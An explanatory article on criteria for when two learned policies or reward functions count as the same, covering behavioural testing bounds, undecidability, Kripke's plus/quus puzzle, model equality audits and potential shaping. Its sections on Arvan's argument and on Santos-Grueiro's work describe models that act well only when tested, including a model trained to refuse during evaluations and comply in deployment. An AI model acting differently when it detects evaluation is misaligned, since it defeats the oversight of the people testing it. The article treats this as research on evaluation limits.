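# When two learned policies or reward functions count as the same

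## What does it mean to ask whether two policies or reward functions are the same?

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, an action or a probability for each action. A reward function is a rule that scores what happens, which developers use to train or judge a policy. People can write either by hand, but many of the important ones now come from a training procedure that adjusts many numbers until the rule does well on examples. A developer who reruns a training script may get a network that produces the same outputs as the old one through different internal steps. Whether it is the same policy depends on whether one compares the outputs, the steps or the script. These comparisons often give different results, and the differences are somewhat different for reward functions than for policies.

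### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from numerical feedback. Sutton and Barto set out its standard mathematics in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook. The learner, called the agent, interacts with an environment that is always in some state. When the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state and produces a single number called the reward. The next state may be random, so a full description of the environment includes the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

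Their worked example is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It has two states, battery high and battery low. When the battery is high, the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one. When it is low, the robot can also recharge. Each can scores +1. Searching brings in more cans than waiting but drains the battery, and if the battery dies, a person has to rescue the robot, which scores −3. "Search when high, recharge when low" is a complete policy for this robot. A policy can also involve chance, such as "search when high; when low, wait with probability 0.7 and recharge with probability 0.3".

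The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which adds up all the rewards still to come and gives later ones less weight:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite, so tasks that end, such as a game of chess, don't need it.

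The can robot's whole policy fits in a table with two rows. One way to learn it is to let the robot act, average the returns that follow each action in each state, and shift towards the actions with the better averages. A language model has far too many possible inputs for a table, so it uses a neural network instead. The network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes a little at a time. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training that follows a language model's first pass over large amounts of text into imitation of example answers, adjustment to human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment with the same title as Lambert's book, applies the same vocabulary to language models, with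 the prompt as the state and the model's response as the action.

The adjustment to human preferences needs a learned reward function, because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. People compare pairs of answers instead, and a second network, the reward model, learns scores that predict their choices. The method did not begin with language. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, Christiano and colleagues trained reward predictors in 2017 from human comparisons between stretches of Atari play and of simulated robot movement. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual formula. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, then

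$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two scores appears. Scores of 2 and 1 predict that people will choose the first answer about 73% of the time, and so do scores of 102 and 101. No quantity of comparisons can tell these two scorings apart.

### One thing, or two things alike

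If two servers run copies of one model file, there are two copies but, for most purposes, one model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* entry distinguishes numerical identity, the relation a thing has only to itself, from qualitative identity, which means sharing properties and comes in degrees. A poodle and a Great Dane are qualitatively alike in that both are dogs, but two poodles share more properties. When people ask whether two policies are the same, they usually mean whether the two are qualitatively alike in every respect that matters, and the question has no answer until someone says which respects those are.

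One precise way to define "the same" is to name an equivalence relation. This is a relation that holds between everything and itself, holds from B to A whenever it holds from A to B, and holds from A to C whenever it holds from A to B and from B to C. For example, "is parallel to" is an equivalence relation on lines, if a line counts as parallel to itself. It sorts lines into groups, one for each direction. Each group is an equivalence class, which contains all the objects that are the same under the relation.

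The condition about chains rules out some plausible standards. For example, giving the same answer on at least 99% of inputs is not an equivalence relation between versions of a model. Suppose each of fifty successive updates changes the answer on 1% of inputs that no earlier update affected. Each version passes the test against the one before it, but the last disagrees with the first on half of all inputs. Near-sameness can still be well worth measuring, but it does not sort models into classes, so a fact about the first version need not hold for later ones.

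### A function as a table and a function as a rule

Policies and reward functions are both mathematical functions, which take an input and give an output. Abramsky (2017), in *Intensionality, Definability and Computation*, gives the modern view of when two functions are the same: f = g exactly when f(x) = g(x) for every x. On this view, a function is just its table of inputs and outputs. Abramsky notes that it displaced an older view, on which a function is a rule for getting from input to output. The older view survives in the theory of computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) gives the example of "add one" and "add two, then subtract one", which have the same table but seem to be different rules.

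Here are two short programs that add up the numbers from 1 to n. The first uses a loop:

```
total = 0
for i from 1 to n:
    total = total + i
return total
```

The second uses a formula:

```
return n * (n + 1) / 2
```

For n = 4, the loop program computes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 and the formula program computes 4 × 5 / 2 = 10. They agree for every positive whole number, which can be proved by induction. The formula is right for n = 1, since 1 × 2 / 2 = 1. If it is right for n − 1, the numbers from 1 to n − 1 add up to (n − 1)n/2, and adding n gives n(n + 1)/2, so it is also right for n.

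The restriction to positive whole numbers matters. For n = −3, the loop never runs and the first program returns 0, while the formula gives 3. How the computer does arithmetic matters too. A computer that stores whole numbers in 32 bits can go up to 2,147,483,647. At n = 50,000, the correct sum of 1,250,025,000 fits, but the formula program multiplies before it halves, and 50,000 × 50,001 does not fit. In many programming languages, it will then return a wrong number. So a claim that two functions have the same table is always about a stated set of inputs and a stated way of running the functions.

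### Three criteria

Behavioural identity means giving the same output, or the same probabilities over outputs, on every possible input. The loop program and the formula program are behaviourally identical over the positive whole numbers when arithmetic is exact.

Structural identity means having the same internal organisation, apart from differences explicitly set aside as irrelevant, such as renaming the variable `total` to `sum`. The loop program performs n additions, while the formula program performs one addition, one multiplication and one halving whatever n is, so they are structurally different on almost any reading.

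Computer scientists have long struggled to decide which differences to ignore when comparing algorithms. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) rejects having the same input-output table as much too coarse a test, since a fast method and a brute-force search through every candidate can have the same table. Requiring identical code is too strict. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in a paper also titled *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise relation in between captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor, which can use either division or repeated subtraction. For 48 and 18, the division version takes remainders (12, then 6, then 0) and the subtraction version goes down through 30, 12 and 6; both return 6. People can reasonably disagree about whether this is one algorithm or two. On a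 very simple machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the difference disappears. An evaluator need not settle what "algorithm" means in general, but the example shows that a judgment about whether two structures are the same has no clear meaning until someone specifies the level of description.

Identity by generating rule means coming from the same written specification or the same training procedure. If a manager asked two programmers for "a program that returns the sum of 1 to n", and one wrote the loop and the other the formula, the programs are the same by this criterion. It can also separate things that the other two criteria join. Among n + 1 guests who each shake hands once with every other guest, there are n(n + 1)/2 handshakes. A program that someone wrote to count handshakes could match the formula program character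 for character, and it would still come from a different specification. (If somebody later decides that the sum should start from 2, only one of the two programs needs changing.)

#### Two networks trained on one task

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 small recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time. Their task was running parity, which means outputting, after each digit of a string of 0s and 1s, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers looked for each network's circuit, defined as the smallest set of internal units that carries the parity. To test a set of units, they replaced its activity with the activity that a different input produces and checked whether the network's answer changed to match. The smallest set that passed, with a success rate above 0.9, had two units in ten of the networks,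 three in nineteen and four in one.

These networks therefore look the same when judged by behaviour, but accuracy records only whether an answer was right. Two networks can both be right while one gives the answer a probability of 0.97 and the other 0.99. A network with a two-unit circuit differs in structure from the network with a four-unit circuit, because renaming units doesn't change how many there are. Two networks with three-unit circuits may or may not match, since circuits of the same size can still differ.

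Judging sameness by the generating rule, here the training procedure, gives yet another answer. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) compares 32 training runs on each of its tasks, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights). If the description of that procedure leaves out the seed, the 32 runs are instances of the same thing. But on the paper's measure of circuit similarity, no two of the 32 reached the threshold of 0.9, and the average pair scored between 0.18 and 0.20.

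#### Two reward functions

Adding 5 to every reward in the can robot's reward function changes every entry in its table. But if the robot runs forever and γ = 0.9, the change adds 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 to the return from every state under every policy, so whichever policy was best before is still best. Behavioural identity can therefore mean either that two reward functions assign the same rewards or that they make the same policies optimal.

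The second comparison depends on the environment. A common reward for learning to escape from a maze is −1 for every step until the exit, which favours a quick escape. Add 2 throughout and each step inside the maze earns +1, so that the best policy is never to leave. The constant that made no difference to the can robot reverses the task here, because in a maze the policy decides how many rewards there will be. (Potential shaping, a subtler way of altering rewards, leaves the ranking of policies alone in both settings.)

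Having the same structure or origin is separate from these other kinds of sameness. A neural network might reproduce the can robot's table of rewards exactly, making it behaviourally identical to the table but structurally different. Two reward models trained by the same procedure on the same human comparisons could differ by 5 points on every answer and still predict the same preferences, because the training formula depends only on the differences between answers' scores.

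Knowing whether two reward functions are the same also doesn't settle whether two policies are the same. The can robot's original and raised rewards are two reward functions with the same best policies. Conversely, if searching and waiting have equal expected returns in some state, one reward function has several best policies, and training may arrive at any of them.

### What the choice changes for an evaluator

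An evaluator, meaning anyone who tests a system to predict or vouch for it, runs the test on one object, but the conclusion nearly always has to cover others, such as the copies on other servers, the compressed version for phones, and next month's retrained model. A criterion of sameness determines which of these the result covers. *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, treats any such criterion as a convention.

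When two policies or reward functions count as the same under a given criterion, some findings about one also hold for the other and some do not. If a parity network answers correctly, so does any network with the same input-output table. But a finding that two particular units carry the parity can be false of another network with identical answers. Similarly, a reward model that ranks honest answers above dishonest ones still does so after 5 is added to every score. If a product blocks every answer that scores below zero, however, the evaluator needs the scores themselves, because adding 5 can change which answers the product blocks.

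Behavioural identity also requires two policies to agree in states an observer may never see. Suppose two policies for the can robot both wait when the battery is high, but when it is low, one searches and the other recharges. In Sutton and Barto's example, waiting does not drain a full battery, so a robot that starts fully charged stays that way, and an observer would never see the policies differ. An evaluator who can start the robot with a low battery will see the difference at once. That is easy to arrange with two states, but a language model has more possible prompts than anyone could try, and as Abramsky points out, calling a procedure finitely many times reveals only a finite part of its table.

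## Can tests show that two policies behave alike on every input?

A deterministic policy always gives the same action on the same input. Two deterministic policies, π₁ and π₂, are behaviourally identical if π₁(x) = π₂(x) for every input x. For policies that involve chance, the condition concerns probabilities:

$$\pi_1(a \mid x) = \pi_2(a \mid x) \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ and every action } a.$$

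Two identical random policies will often act differently on the same input, just as two fair coins land differently half the time. Two different random policies can also have the same most likely action. Suppose one can-collecting robot with a low battery waits with probability 0.7 and recharges with probability 0.3, while another uses 0.6 and 0.4. An evaluator who records only the most likely action will see "wait" from both. An evaluator who samples their actions will need about 350 from each robot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test.

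### Every input, or every input reached

A weaker condition than behavioural identity requires two policies to agree only in the states that one of them can reach from a given start in a given environment. Suppose π₂ has the same action probabilities as π₁ in every state that π₁ can reach. Both policies begin in the same place and act alike there, so they move to the same next states with the same probabilities, and this repeats at every later step. They therefore produce the same histories with the same probabilities, and an observer who only watches cannot tell them apart. They may act differently if the start or the environment changes, as with the two robots that differ only when the battery is low.

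For a language model, the state includes whatever the model has written so far. Two models could give the same answer to every prompt and still continue differently from an opening sentence that neither would write. Some interfaces let a developer write the first words of the model's answer, which can reveal the difference.

### What a run of agreeing tests supports

Suppose two deterministic policies disagree on a fraction p of the inputs in some distribution, such as the prompts that a company's customers send. The chance that n independently drawn inputs all show agreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

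$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the rate of disagreement after n agreeing tests: if the true rate were any higher, a clean run of n tests would happen less than 5% of the time.

With n = 3,000 agreeing tests, the bound on how often the policies differ is 0.1%, which allows 10,000 differing outputs over ten million uses. To lower the bound to one differing output in ten million uses, the evaluator needs 30 million agreeing tests. If one of the 3,000 tests shows a disagreement, the policies are not identical, but they may still be close, since the bound rises only to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%.

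The test inputs have to be drawn independently. If an evaluator makes 3,000 prompts by rewording 100 originals, and policies that agree on an original nearly always agree on its rewordings, the evaluator effectively has closer to 100 tests than 3,000.

The bound also holds only for the distribution that supplied the inputs. Suppose two models disagree on every prompt in Welsh, and one test prompt in 20,000 is in Welsh. There is an 86% chance that 3,000 tests will include no Welsh at all, yet a school that prompts the models only in Welsh would see them disagree every time. To apply the bound to another distribution, an evaluator needs some limit on how much the two distributions differ. If no input is more than c times as likely in use as it was in testing, the bound becomes 3c/n. For the Welsh school, c is 20,000 and the bound is 2,000%, which is uninformative because the disagreement rate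 can't exceed 100% anyway.

The same arithmetic works for two reward models if the evaluator draws pairs of answers and counts how often the models rank a pair in opposite orders. But developers use a reward model to train a policy towards high-scoring answers. Those answers matter most, and the bound may not cover them because they may be quite unlike the ones in the test.

### Deciding the question exactly

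No method can decide for every pair of programs whether they agree on all inputs, though an evaluator might be able to prove that two particular policies agree without sampling. In 1953, Henry Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program it receives, whether the function that program computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have that property or all lack it. Rice's theorem applies here because computing the same function as some fixed program is a property that some computable functions have and others lack.

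No general method can decide whether two programs agree on every input. For any program M, we can write a second program that takes a number n, runs M for n steps, and returns 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This second program returns 0 on every input exactly when M never stops. A general method for deciding whether two programs agree could compare it with a program that always returns 0, and so decide whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

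This result does not apply to a neural network with a maximum input length and finite numerical precision, because such a network has only finitely many inputs, and an evaluator could in principle try them all. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens, which is too many to test in practice.

Cleverer methods can help with small networks, but the worst case remains hard. Simple network units can compute AND, OR and NOT on 0s and 1s, so one can turn any logical formula into a network that outputs 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. That network matches "always output 0" exactly when no assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. Deciding whether two networks with inputs of 0s and 1s are equivalent is therefore coNP-complete. An input on which two networks differ is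 a short proof that they are not equivalent, but every known general method of proving that they agree everywhere can take time that grows exponentially with the number of input variables.

A finite set of tests can be conclusive when the evaluator knows something about the internals of the systems being tested. Consider devices that read a string of symbols, have a fixed number of internal states, and answer yes or no. If two such devices with m and n states differ, they differ on some string of at most m + n − 2 symbols. For example, the smallest device that tracks whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s has two states. To prove that another device with at most four states always agrees with it, an evaluator needs to try only the 31 strings of four digits or fewer, including the empty one. Without the four-state limit, agreement on those 31 strings would not show that the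 devices agree on longer ones.

### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known example of two functions that agree on everything anyone has tried, in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Imagine a person who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), a paper on testing language models, gives the definition:

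$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every sum she has ever done fits both functions. If she meant quus, then the answer that accords with her past usage is 5.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains the problems with the obvious replies. If she says that she learned a general rule for adding, the sceptic can give the words of that rule a nonstandard meaning too. If she appeals to how she would answer if asked, the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for numbers so long that she would die before taking them in. People also make systematic mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and we want to call that a wrong answer to an addition problem rather than a right answer to some other problem.

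Kripke's sceptic allows a person perfect knowledge of her own mind and past behaviour, and still asks what makes it true that she meant plus. An evaluator has the more ordinary problem of whether two model files give the same output. If their weights and settings are fixed, anyone can run them and see whether their answers to 68 + 57 match. Kripke's example is still relevant because, however many sums the evaluator tries, infinitely many functions fit the answers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* draws the stronger conclusion that a model based solely on finite past uses cannot capture what "plus" refers to. That doesn't matter for behavioural identity, because a network that returned the right sum for every pair of numbers would be behaviourally identical to an adder, whatever it meant by "plus", if anything.

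### Arvan's argument against testing

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, uses the same kind of example to argue that safety testing of language models cannot work. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion piece from January 2025, he compares two functions that a model might have learned. One is "tell humans the truth". The other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. (That date has passed without any such event, but he could have chosen a later one.)

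Arvan argues that people can put a model in so many situations that researchers will only ever examine a tiny part of them. Some of the most important situations can't be tested safely, such as giving a model real power over humanity. Whatever evidence researchers collect, infinitely many misaligned functions will fit it. He concludes that no research, including interpretability (the study of a network's inner workings), can establish whether a model will misbehave until it does. In his view, people can get adequate behaviour from AI systems only the way they get it from each other, through policing, military force and social incentives.

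Arvan is right that no finite set of tests can establish that a model will tell the truth in situations unlike the tested ones, if "establish" means "prove from outputs alone". (He overstates the number of possible prompts when he calls them uncountable. Prompts are finite strings of symbols, so they are countable, and a limit on length makes their number finite, though still far too large to try them all.) But he also concludes that research cannot tell us which of two functions a model has learned, because both fit the data equally well. That doesn't follow if there are other grounds for thinking one of them more likely. His remedy also has the problem he finds in testing, because any evidence that deterrence works on a model will come from finitely many situations too.

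#### Simplicity and the habits of training

Let D be a set of correct answers to sums with numbers below 57. Plus and quus both predict D with certainty, so by Bayes' rule

$$\frac{P(\text{quus} \mid D)}{P(\text{plus} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{quus})}{P(\text{plus})}.$$

The tests do not change the relative odds of plus and quus. Someone who thought quus a million times less likely than plus before the tests should still think so afterwards. The number of quus-like functions does not determine these odds either. Counting gives the odds only when each possibility is equally likely, as with lottery tickets, and training is not equally likely to produce every function.

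The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1983 that plus is the better candidate because it is more natural than quus, which is "worse by a disjunction". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two objections. The first is that a single notion of naturalness may not cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. The second is that people know what they mean without comparing the simplicity of hypotheses about their own past speech. The second objection has little force against an evaluator, who does have to infer a function from its outputs and so has good reason to compare hypotheses.

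The evaluator needs to know something about which functions training tends to produce, called its inductive bias. A special case at 57 would use some of a network's capacity without improving its results on training sums below 57, so quus is a poor guess. A more realistic alternative to plus is a function that adds well for numbers of the length common in training but makes more mistakes as the numbers get longer. Similarly, "tell the truth until a certain midnight" is unlikely to be learned if nothing in training depends on the date. But "behave well when someone is checking" could be easy to learn if developers reward good behaviour mostly when they check. Knowledge of inductive bias can therefore give reason to doubt far-fetched alternatives like quus while leaving some of the worrying ones plausible.

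#### Looking inside

Knowing how a model adds gives an evaluator grounds for trusting it on untested sums. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a small network trained on modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after a maximum, like hours on a clock. Researchers found that the network combines several wave-like curves, each peaking at the right answer and at some wrong ones. The false peaks suppress each other, so the right answer, where all the curves peak, stands out. The paper also describes a general addition circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. It argues that this circuit supports trust in unseen sums as long as the model keeps using the circuit and the circuit keeps controlling the output.

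The quus problem could arise again with that condition. A network might contain a circuit that adds correctly and also a part that takes over when a number reaches 57. The evaluator has to show that no such part exists, and researchers usually look for one by running the network on selected inputs and watching what happens inside. Arvan's point about finite samples applies to that method but not to interpretability in principle. The weights and the program that runs them determine the output on every input, so a proof about them would cover untested inputs too, but the amount of work it would take is an obstacle.

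### Policies that can tell a test from real use

So far the tests have had no effect on what the policy does. A model may instead pick up on signs that it is in a test, such as the wording of its instructions, and act differently when they are present. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about this case. A hypothesis θ is a complete account of how an agent would behave in every possible interaction. It gives a policy π_θ(a | h, z), where h is the history of the interaction and z is a signal that carries some information about whether a test is under way. The theorem has three assumptions:

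1. *Finite behavioural evaluation.* The evaluator sees behaviour only on a finite set of histories.
2. *Conditional expressivity.* The possible hypotheses include some whose policies depend on the signal z.
3. *Latent divergence.* There are two different hypotheses whose policies coincide on the tested histories and diverge on others.

Then no test of behaviour alone on those histories can tell the two hypotheses apart. The probability of any tested history is the product of the evaluator's probabilities for each prompt and the policy's probabilities for each reply, averaged over the signal. All these factors are equal under the two hypotheses, so the results have the same distribution under both, however many times the tests are repeated.

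The proof depends almost entirely on the assumption of latent divergence, which is that two policies coincide on all the tested histories and differ elsewhere. It follows almost immediately that those tests cannot separate the policies, and the proof would also hold for policies that ignore the signal. The signal matters because it makes such pairs plausible. A model doesn't need a strange exception at some particular number if it can act one way in tests and another way outside them.

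Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. The grid has a bridge, which always has visible guardrails in the test layouts. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while another takes a safe path when it sees enough guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When guardrails were present in only half of the layouts, the first failed in 0.024% of episodes and the second in 48.381%.

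Santos-Grueiro also built a language model of this kind by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to output the label "refuse" when its instructions indicated an evaluation and "comply" when they indicated deployment. On new prompts it chose the intended label every time. He takes this as an answer to the appeal to simplicity, because ordinary training on about 1,500 examples was enough to produce a policy that switches. But those examples explicitly included the switch, so the result doesn't show how often training would produce such a policy without them.

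The switch also often failed when he reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. The model chose the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and in about two thirds of cases it produced no valid label. An evaluator who varied the wording would have noticed that something was wrong with this particular model.

Santos-Grueiro does not offer the theorem as a universal impossibility result. He allows that with a sufficiently restricted class of policies, such as ones without memory, tests could in principle identify the policy. Nor does he claim that tests are useless or that a model which passes them is deceiving anyone. He also derives a limit on how far behaviour can shift between testing and use:

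$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z; R)}.$$

Here R is the setting (test or real use), I(Z; R) is the amount of information, in nats, that the agent's observations give about R, and V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions. If the observations give 0.005 nats, V is at most 0.1. Making tests hard to distinguish from real use therefore constrains the model, but it may not constrain it enough, since a difference of 10 percentage points still allows for a rare disaster.

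### Comparing samples of text

Most language models in use sample each token from a probability distribution, so even two runs of the same model seldom produce the same paragraph. Counting matching outputs is therefore a poor test of whether two models are the same. One could make each model always choose its most likely next token, but Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that this checks only the most likely tokens rather than the whole distribution.

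They compared distributions because many companies offer access to Meta's Llama models over the internet, and a customer cannot see whether a company has altered the model, for instance by quantizing it (storing the weights with less precision to save money). In their two-sample test, the auditor collects completions of the same prompts from the reference model, with distribution P, and from the company's service, with distribution Q, and tests the hypothesis that P = Q.

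The test needs a kernel k, which is a measure of similarity between two completions. Theirs counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. "The cat sat" and "the dog sat" match in two places out of three. For each prompt, the auditor then estimates

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\, y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')],$$

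and averages over prompts. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. It is large when completions resemble others from the same source more than they resemble completions from the other source. To find out whether an estimate is larger than chance would produce, the auditor can pool the completions, shuffle the labels that mark their source, and recompute the figure many times. If P = Q, the real labels should do no better than shuffled ones.

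This kernel can fail to distinguish two different distributions. Suppose P gives "hot soup" or "cold beer" with equal probability, and Q gives "hot beer" or "cold soup" with equal probability. Two draws from P match in one position on average, as do two draws from Q, or one draw from each. The MMD is therefore 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and no number of samples will distinguish P from Q. A kernel that counts only exact matches between whole completions would distinguish them, because P and Q have no completions in common. But long completions may never repeat exactly, even within one source, so that kernel needs far more data. Gao and colleagues accept the limitation in exchange for a test that works with small samples.

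The simulations used 25 prompts, completions of up to 50 tokens, and an average of ten completions per prompt from each source. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to text so that it can later recognise the text as its own. The test was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It could usually detect one pass of further training on 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

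Gao and colleagues then audited 31 services from nine companies in summer 2024. A service failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Eleven failed, including all four from Perplexity and three of the four from Amazon. Chance alone would produce fewer than one failure on average, so most of these differences are very likely real, and some were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

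A failure in this audit does not show that a service is worse. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two services was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy (R² = 0.392). The 20 services that passed may still differ from the reference, because the rule for flagging a service and the character-by-character comparison of text both reduced the test's power. The results also apply only to the prompts tested, and only to that summer, since a company can change a model and keep its name.

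### What an evaluator has to state

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence of sameness, because a small enough test will almost never find one. An evaluator who wants to support sameness should choose a tolerance in advance and try to reject the hypothesis that the difference exceeds it. The 3/n bound allows this for deterministic policies. If two policies agree on all 3,000 tests, the evaluator can reject any disagreement rate above 0.1% at 95% confidence. For random policies, the evaluator also has to choose a measure of distance. With the kernel that Gao and colleagues use, the distance can be zero even when the policies differ, as in the soup and beer example.

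A conclusion drawn from tests should name the distribution of inputs, what counted as a difference, the tolerance and the level of confidence. Tests can support the claim that two models disagree on fewer than 0.1% of prompts like those our customers sent in March, but the claim that the models behave identically needs a proof or an exhaustive check. One input with reproducibly different outputs refutes the claim of identical behavior for deterministic policies, however the evaluator found it. With random policies, the evaluator needs enough samples to rule out chance.

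## When do two reward functions call for the same behaviour?

Developers use a reward function to train or rank policies, and seldom care about its individual scores. Two functions with quite different scores can do either job equally well, so requiring them to agree on every input is often stricter than necessary. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general method for choosing a looser test. Two reward functions count as equivalent if something computed from each, such as its best policies, is the same for both. Each choice of what to compute gives an equivalence relation, and some of these relations are stricter than others.

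### Equal scores, equal rankings and equal optima

Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π, averaged over the random start and everything random that follows. Here are three relations between reward functions R₁ and R₂ in a given environment, from strictest to loosest:

1. *Equal scores.* R₁(s, a, s′) = R₂(s, a, s′) for every transition.
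2. *Same ranking of all policies.* For every two policies π and π′, J₁(π) ≥ J₁(π′) exactly when J₂(π) ≥ J₂(π′).
3. *Same optimal policies.* A policy is optimal under R₁ exactly when it is optimal under R₂.

Two reward functions that give equal scores also give equal returns, so they rank policies the same way. The optimal policies are at the top of the ranking, so two functions with the same ranking have the same optimal policies.

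Two reward functions can call for the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that can go to A, B or C. The user likes A best, then B, then C, but the agent has learned a reward function that ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the place the user likes least. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that such pairs of reward functions exist in every environment that offers a real choice, except when there is only one state and two actions.

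Two reward functions can rank individual actions the same way but rank policies differently, because policies can involve chance. Suppose an agent makes one choice among three actions. One reward function gives them rewards of 3, 2.5 and 1, and another gives 3, 1.5 and 1, so both put the actions in the same order. A policy that flips a coin between the best and worst actions has an expected return of 2 under both functions. That is worse than always taking the middle action under the first function, but better under the second. Reward functions that rank all policies the same way must therefore agree on the relative sizes of the gaps between actions, and can differ only in overall scale and in additions that affect all policies equally.

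Reward functions can differ much more if they only need to have the same optimal policies. We can start from one reward function, give each state any new value, adjust the rewards so that the best actions in each state achieve exactly that value, and make every other action worse by any amount. Skalse and Abate prove that this procedure produces every reward function with the same optimal policies, and no others.

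### Potential shaping

The best-known way to change rewards without changing the ranking is potential shaping. A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, with 0 for any terminal state (a state in which the task is over). The shaped reward adds the discounted potential of the new state and subtracts the potential of the old one:

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. To see why, add up the extra terms along a path through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, discounting each as usual:

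$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes, leaving only the first and last terms. If the path ends in a terminal state, Φ(s_T) is 0. If it goes on forever, γ^T shrinks towards 0, and so does the last term, provided the potentials are bounded. In both cases the return changes by −Φ(s₀). A policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

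For example, let γ = 0.9 and suppose an agent moves from A to C, where the task ends. It can go through B, with a reward of 0 for the first move and 1 for the second, or go directly, with a reward of 0.5. Let the potentials be Φ(A) = 2, Φ(B) = 5 and Φ(C) = 0.

| Move | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B to C | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −4 |
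| A to C | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −1.5 |

Before shaping, the route through B has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the direct route has a return of 0.5. After shaping, the route through B has a return of 2.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = −1.1 and the direct route has a return of −1.5. Shaping lowers both returns by 2, which is the potential of A, so the route through B is still better by 0.4.

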